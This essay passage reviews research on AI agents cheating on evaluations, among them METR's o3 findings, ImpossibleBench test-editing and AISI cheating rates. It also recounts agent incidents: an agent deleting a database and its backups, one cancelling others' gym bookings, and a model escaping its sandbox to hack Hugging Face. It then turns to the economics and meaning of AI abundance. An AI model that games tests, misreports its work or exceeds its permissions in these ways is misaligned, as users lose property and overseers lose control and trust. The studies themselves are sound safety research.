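The frequency varied widely by task. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 did it in every run of one of those tasks. METR suspects the rate was higher partly because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. Even at 0.7 per cent, an agent given 100 jobs would have about an even chance of cheating at least once, if each job carried that risk independently.

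Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR knew of only one case in which a person paid to do its tasks had cheated in a similar way.

It is often hard to tell a clever solution from a cheat, so *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses programming tasks that no model can pass honestly. The automatic tests are altered to contradict the written description of the task, which the models are told to follow. A model that passes must therefore have violated its instructions, for example by editing the tests. When a single expected answer was changed, GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of tasks drawn from real software projects but only 2.9 per cent of short programming puzzles.

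In another version they added a test that contradicted an existing one, and here they also varied the instructions. GPT-5's results were as follows.

| Task | Instructions | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| Short puzzles | Loose | 92% |
| Short puzzles | Strict | 1% |
| Software projects | Loose | 66% |
| Software projects | Strict | 54% |
| Software projects | Strict, with the option of calling in a person | 9% |

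The strict instructions told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. They nearly eliminated cheating on the puzzles but helped much less on the larger projects, where giving the model a way out of the task worked better. The same option lowered o3's cheating rate from 49 to 12 per cent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. Every task was impossible, so these figures apply to cases in which a user asks for something the model can't honestly deliver. They don't estimate how often models cheat in ordinary work.

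Most such studies concern programming, where a computer can check the result. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduced eight test settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer-service model had to send each customer a link for rating its performance, and the researchers checked whether it left out the link more often with angry customers. In another, an email assistant sorted its user's messages, one of which recommended replacing it with a better assistant. Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the rules at least sometimes in most settings. Grok 4, made by Musk's company xAI, had the highest average rate, and the two Claude models had the lowest.

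They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in which developers reward a model for reaching correct answers, mostly to problems that a program can check. The rate of gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. But gaming also rose outside coding, which suggests that habits learned in training carry over to other kinds of work. If so, a flawed score during training and misgeneralisation afterwards can compound each other.

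Newer models still behave this way. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found the highest cheating rate of any public model it had tested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR was trying to estimate the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports.

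Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all of its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. All five models in its cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1 per cent of the time, The Decoder reports in *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When asked afterwards, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, so o3's ten straight admissions are not typical.

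After replaying a July test that had gone wrong, AISI reported in October 2026 that a model often took actions it judged harmful when asked about them separately. AISI had run the original test with internet access and without the developers' usual cyber safeguards, conditions that ordinary users do not have.

### Agents at work, and the Genie coefficient

An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a browser or an email account, so it can take many steps towards a goal without checking back. In *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026), the computer security writer Bruce Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan give examples of agents that take surprising steps. In one, the programmer Simon Willison asked Anthropic's Fable to track down a stray scroll bar in a web application. Fable found the bug, but along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot tool and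 set up a local web server.

Other cases in 2026 caused real damage. In April an agent doing a routine task at a company ran into a problem and, while trying to solve it, deleted the company's database and all the backups. In August an agent reportedly got someone into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's reservations. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) counts both as genie behaviour. The gym booking is a clear example, because the user got the place he asked for and other people lost theirs. Deleting the database may have been an ordinary mistake, unless it somehow served the task.

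The most dramatic case happened in July, when OpenAI tested how well an unreleased model could hack. It had switched off the model's safety filters and confined it to an environment that was meant to be isolated. The model got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, apparently to get the answers to the test. *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) treats this as a genie taking its goal literally. Nobody had asked the model to attack a real company, but OpenAI had asked it to hack, so the incident is weak evidence of how an agent with its filters on would behave in an ordinary task such as booking a flight.

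A handful of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is, and Schneier and Raghavan want to measure it with a "Genie coefficient", a pun on the Gini coefficient of income inequality. It would express the gap between what a user asked for and what the AI did. They distinguish two ways an agent can go wrong. A Dionysus genie, named after the god who granted Midas his wish, misreads the request. Asked to deal with spam calls, it changes your phone number. A golem genie, named after the clay guardian of Prague who protected his community beyond reason, understands the request but fulfils it by harmful means. Asked for a concert ticket, it might pose as millions of buyers and crowd out everyone else. A single task can involve both faults.

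Schneier and Raghavan would have people judge an agent's actions by what a reasonable person would have taken the request to mean. Plain mistakes, such as fetching the wrong quarter's sales figures, would not count as genie-like behaviour, and neither would attacks in which an outsider tricks the agent. The test tasks would include tempting misreadings and shortcuts, and some would be impossible to complete honestly. The same model would also be run with different tools and degrees of freedom, to find out which limits prevent genie-like behaviour.

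They would score an agent by its worst behaviour and weight each failure by the harm it would cause. If one agent orders the wrong coffee ten times in a thousand errands, and another makes a single mistake that empties its user's bank account, a simple count of mistakes would favour the second. The score must also reflect whether the agent does the work, because an agent that refused every request would otherwise look perfect.

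Readers of Schneier's blog raised good objections. The tests need real temptations inside a sealed copy of a real system, and the OpenAI incident had just shown that the seal can fail. An AI may also be able to tell it is being tested. Another reader disputed the suggestion that a user should answer only for the plain intent of a request, and compared someone who relies on an unreliable agent to a company that builds a bridge with substandard steel.

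EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026), a newsletter post by a developer who works with such agents, rejects the claim that there are hardly any measures of intent, because people have been trying to measure it since ChatGPT came out. It argues that the underlying problem is "unobserved authority", meaning that people give agents sweeping powers and then don't watch what they do. A better test would record whether an agent asks for approval before a consequential step. In the developer's work, the agent finds the cause of a bug and proposes the smallest reasonable fix, and a person approves it before anything changes.

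The criticism is partly fair. ImpossibleBench and the eight-setting study already measure parts of what Schneier and Raghavan want measured, and the two acknowledge that such work exists but say that nothing ties it together. The existing tests mostly leave out the unspoken part of a request. ImpossibleBench can identify a cheat with certainty only because it specifies which instruction takes priority, but hardly anyone would think to tell an agent not to cancel strangers' gym bookings. Limiting an agent's permissions would prevent many disasters regardless of what the model understood, though a person who has to approve every step loses much of the benefit of having an agent. In September 2026 Schneier and Raghavan still described the coefficient as a proposal, and no scores appear to have been published.

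### What training can change

Schneier and Raghavan expect genie-like behaviour to decline once companies compete to do well on a measure of it. METR is more cautious, because training a model against a detector of cheating may teach it to cheat in ways the detector misses. It would rather developers used the detector to find and fix faults in the scoring.

Another approach is to teach a model why some conduct is wrong. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. So did training on stories of AIs behaving well, which lends some support to Musk's request for different stories about AI. Training directly on cases like those in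 the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits.

This is encouraging, because the lesson carried over even though giving advice is very different from facing the dilemma oneself. But in December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model may therefore behave well in every situation its developers thought to include in training and still behave quite differently on an unfamiliar task.

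## If every wish is granted as intended

Musk's other worry at Lancaster House arises if developers fix all this and AI systems reliably do what people mean. If AI then does all the work and everyone shares in the resulting abundance and high income, people will have to find meaning in something other than being needed.

Sunak replied that he believed "work gives you meaning", The Independent reported, and asked where people would get their drive and purpose without it. Musk answered that people still race each other at the Olympics and find it fulfilling, even though machines already go faster than any human, according to Skeptic's transcript. He also recommended Banks's Culture novels. Musk joked, as Taylor (2023) recorded in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future*, that when he is toiling away at three in the morning, he wonders why he doesn't just wait for the AI to do it. The joke gives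 Sunak's concern some support. If a man who loves his work loses heart at the thought that a machine could do it, sport may not do much to make up for the loss.

Sunak also doubted that jobs would disappear. He cited research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggesting that about 60 per cent of jobs at the time of the study had not existed 40 years earlier. But people took those new jobs because machines could not do them. If AI can do every task better and more cheaply, it can do the new jobs too, except where customers want a human being.

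By September 2026 Musk was answering much as Sunak had. Outside the White House he promised that everyone in the world could have better medical care than he had, and a reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job". Musk replied that "Jobs have always changed", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*. Hilotin, in *Elon Musk*, a Gulf News article, reports his argument that AI would increase the demand for human labour. But Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, quotes him predicting that work will be optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in 10 or 15. Both forecasts can be right only if demand for workers rises first and collapses later.

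### Who pays for universal high income

In 2023 Musk did not explain how a universal high income would reach people. In April 2026 he wrote on X that cheques from the federal government were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The Washington Times (2026) also reported his claim that the cheques would not cause inflation because AI and robots would produce goods "far in excess of the increase in the money supply".

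The arithmetic is sound. If spending grows by 20 per cent while output grows by 50 per cent, prices fall by a fifth on average. But the extra output has to arrive before the cheques do, or at the same time. That September, President Trump promised $5,000 to every adult citizen if his party won the midterm elections. Axios' *The macroeconomics of $5K checks* (2026) warned that borrowing another trillion dollars or so for this risked overheating an economy already at full employment, when the deficit was already around $2 trillion a year.

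A high income would cost far more. Cheques of $50,000 would total more than $10 trillion a year, about a third of what the United States now produces. If AI multiplied output tenfold, the same cheques would take only 3 or 4 per cent of it. So Musk's plan would be affordable in the future he predicts, if the government could collect the money.

Musk's forecasts about jobs and the national debt are hard to reconcile. Allen reported that Musk told Isaacson in the 2026 podcast that "AI and robots" were the only way to solve the debt. DOGE, his cost-cutting drive in the Trump administration, had convinced him that the government would never solve it by cutting spending. Faster growth does make an existing debt easier to carry. But the federal government raises most of its revenue from taxes on wages, and in a world without jobs it would have to tax the owners of the machines instead.

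The basic-income scholar Karl Widerquist thinks Musk leaves this out. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he agrees that automation makes a generous income affordable, and regards "universal high income" as a new name for a good basic income. He calls the inflation forecast possible but wishful, and says the rich should be willing to pay more tax. He and Jack Rossbach estimate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would have cost over 9 per cent of national output half a century ago and would cost 2.67 per cent today, yet the country has not introduced one.

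This is the critics' best argument because it doesn't require pessimism about the technology. Widerquist overstates his case when he says that most Americans have shared little if at all in half a century of growth. Middle incomes after taxes and benefits have risen, though much more slowly than those at the top. His figure for the cost of ending poverty doesn't depend on that claim. Musk's promise that everyone will have access to the genie doesn't answer the critics' argument, since anyone can use a free search engine but the profits go to its shareholders.

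Musk has since started to offer people a stake. Chapman (2026) reported in *Musk pledges to give a share of his SpaceX company* that the AI company Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund in October 2026, and that Musk recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". He then pledged one SpaceX share to every child in America. *Musk to gift SpaceX shares to American children* (Goswami, 2026) gives an estimate that this was worth about 1 per cent of his SpaceX holding. In November he doubled the pledge, to about $18 billion for some 72 million children, according to Reuters' *Musk pledges two SpaceX shares for every American child* (2026). Lin (2026) explains in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'* that SpaceX will issue new shares for half of it, which dilutes the other investors.

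Each child would get about $250, which would earn $12.50 a year at a return of 5 per cent. Musk calls the gift the first of many, and shares could in principle spread the gains from AI widely, but this amount is far from a high income. In Common Dreams' *Top Economist Says Elon Musk Needs to 'Pay More Taxes'* (2026), the economist Gabriel Zucman objected that Americans need billionaires to "pay their fair share", not to make "grand promises of generosity". Unlike a gift, a tax doesn't leave recipients dependent on the donor's continued goodwill.

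Musk has also said that there will be no poverty and so no need to save. This is bad advice even for someone who finds his forecast likely, because a person who stops saving could be destitute if he is wrong, while one who keeps saving misses a few holidays if he is right.

### What stays scarce

Musk's prediction of "no shortage of goods and services" is hard to reconcile with his own complaints as a manufacturer. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, he said that electricity output outside China was almost flat, that gas turbines were sold out through 2030, and that only three companies in the world cast the turbines' blades and vanes. He asked whether data centres were supposed to run on "magical electricity fairies". He proposes putting solar-powered computers in space. Engineering may well solve shortages of this kind, but it cannot solve some others.

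In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished two kinds of need. People feel the first kind, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbours have. The second kind is satisfied only by having more than the neighbours, and may be insatiable because it rises with the general standard of living. Keynes thought the first kind might soon be met. He predicted that people in progressive countries would be four to eight times richer within a century, and that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might be enough to share out the remaining work.

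Bostrom discussed what became of that forecast in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). He thinks people work perhaps 25 per cent less than they used to, and have taken most of their productivity gains as extra consumption, much of it in competition with one another. His example is two billionaires who each want the biggest yacht in the world. If one has a 200-metre yacht, the other builds a 210-metre one, and no amount of economic growth can satisfy both. The same goes for a particular house by the sea, because if every bidder's income doubles, the price doubles and the same family gets the house.

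Wishes can also conflict when nobody cares about status. Suppose one resident of a street asks her AI for quiet nights and another asks his for a nightclub. Both systems have understood their requests, but neither can fully grant its user's wish without defeating the other user's. Bostrom separates the technical problem of getting AI to do what people want from the political problem of what people then do with it, including war and oppression. Musk called the genie an equaliser, but giving everybody one doesn't settle whose wish prevails. People would still need laws, and unless very few people had genies, the genies would have to refuse some requests.

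### Lottery winners and people without work

Whether granted wishes make people's lives worse is partly an empirical question. In 2016, Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedish lottery players, just over 400 of whom had won at least 1.5 million kronor (about $230,000). *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, from the Swedish Institute for Social Research, summarises the results. More than a decade after winning, the large winners were more satisfied with their lives than people who had won little or nothing. Most had kept a good part of the money, and many had cut their working hours. They also rated themselves slightly happier, but not by a statistically significant amount. Their satisfaction with their health, friends and family was no different.

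This counts against the folk belief that sudden wealth ruins people, but it is weaker evidence about the future Musk describes. A prize makes a few people richer than their neighbours, which may be part of why they are satisfied, and a universal income would not give anyone that advantage. Prizes of this size also rarely pay for a lifetime without work, so winners who cut their hours are closer to Keynes's short week than to a world with no jobs. And the winners still lived among people who worked and might need their help.

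Sunak could fairly cite two studies of unemployment, which give a much gloomier picture. Richard Lucas and colleagues followed more than 24,000 Germans over 15 years and reported in 2004 that people's life satisfaction fell sharply when they lost their jobs and, on average, did not fully recover even after they found new ones. Liliana and Rainer Winkelmann, also using German data, concluded in 1998 that unemployment itself mattered much more than the loss of income.

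But an unemployed person lives in a society that expects people to work. Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in 2014 that unemployed Germans became markedly more satisfied when they reached retirement, although they had no job before or after. A plausible explanation is that nobody expects a pensioner to work. If so, much of the misery of unemployment would disappear if nobody were expected to work.

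The Austrian village of Marienthal is a reason for caution. After its textile mill closed around 1930, about three quarters of its families came to live on unemployment payments, so being out of work was normal there. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues, who studied the village, found that people with far more free time did less with it. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half in two years. But the villagers were also very poor, and poverty alone can make people listless. In Musk's future, people would have money, unlike the villagers, and would live among others who don't work, unlike the lottery winners. No one has been able to survey a population like that.

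### Purpose when nobody needs you

Keynes looked for evidence among the idle rich, whom he called an "advance guard" for everyone else. He thought most of them had "failed disastrously" to use their freedom well, and he expected something like a general "nervous breakdown" as people lost the struggle that evolution had fitted them for. He quoted a charwoman's epitaph in which she looks forward to doing nothing for ever while others in heaven sing, and he remarked that life there would be tolerable only for the singers.

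Keynes had little evidence that leisure would make people unhappy. He mentioned the bored wives of well-to-do men, but most professions were closed to those women or hard to enter, so their unhappiness may have had as much to do with exclusion as with leisure. He expected later generations, with practice, to handle leisure better than the rich of 1930 did. He also noted that it will remain reasonable to work for other people's benefit after it has stopped being reasonable to work for one's own.

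In *Deep Utopia*, which Musk endorsed with the single word "Yeah," Bostrom (2024) assumes that AI arrives safely and people use it well, and asks what they would then live for. Hammerton (2024), in a review of the book, distinguishes a shallow version of this problem from a deep one. In the shallow version, people lose their jobs, and Bostrom's answer is a culture that teaches them to enjoy hobbies, art, nature and conversation. In the deep version, effort is pointless even in private life, because tiny machines can exercise your body while you sleep and an AI can edit a new language into your brain.

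Musk's reply about sport is a small version of Bostrom's idea of artificial purpose. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but the goal she has adopted includes the rule that she must use a club. Even if machines did everything else, people could adopt similar goals that include a rule against asking the AI. Chess supports this, because people still play with great enthusiasm even though computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. But most of those players also have jobs or families that need them, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that games could fill a whole life.

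Bostrom thinks that other people can provide less arbitrary purposes. If a friend wants you to write the speech for her wedding yourself, an AI cannot do it for you, however good its speech. Family traditions and religious rituals may work the same way. This seems the most convincing part of his answer, because it depends on people continuing to care about one another, not on their being better than machines at anything.

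It is also vulnerable to another of Musk's wishes. When Sunak asked at Lancaster House what excited him about AI, Musk mentioned companionship and said an AI friend would be great for one of his sons, who has trouble making friends. Such a friend might do a lonely child good. But if most people came to prefer AI friends, fewer would want anything from each other, and people would lose the purposes that Bostrom thinks are safest.

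Hammerton's main complaint is that Bostrom doesn't finish the argument. Bostrom suggests that intense pleasure and beauty could make up for a loss of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh them against that loss. According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz's theory, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which people in this utopia could no longer do. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating what is good might be enough. He offers a theory under which it is, but doesn't systematically defend it against rival theories.

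People in Banks's novels fill their time with games, parties, art and dangerous sports. Yet in *The Player of Games* (1988), one of the Culture's best players has grown bored with winning, and he recovers his appetite for playing only in a brutal foreign empire where a game decides who rules. Many of the other novels follow people who work at the edges of the Culture, among societies that still have wars and poverty. Novelists need trouble for their plots as much as tellers of wish tales do, so this doesn't prove that the citizens at home are unhappy. The Culture also has no money, and nobody owns the machines that run it, so Banks could skip the question of who pays for everyone's high income. Musk can't.
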